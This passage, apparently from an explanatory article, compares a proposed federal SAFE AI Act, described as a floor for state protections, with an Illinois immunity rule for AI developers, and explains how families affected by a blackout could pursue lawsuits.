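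A federal law might not prevent them from adopting it. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. If both became law, the families in the blackout could sue the developer under whichever was more generous. Illinois's immunity, by contrast, would end as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for developers.
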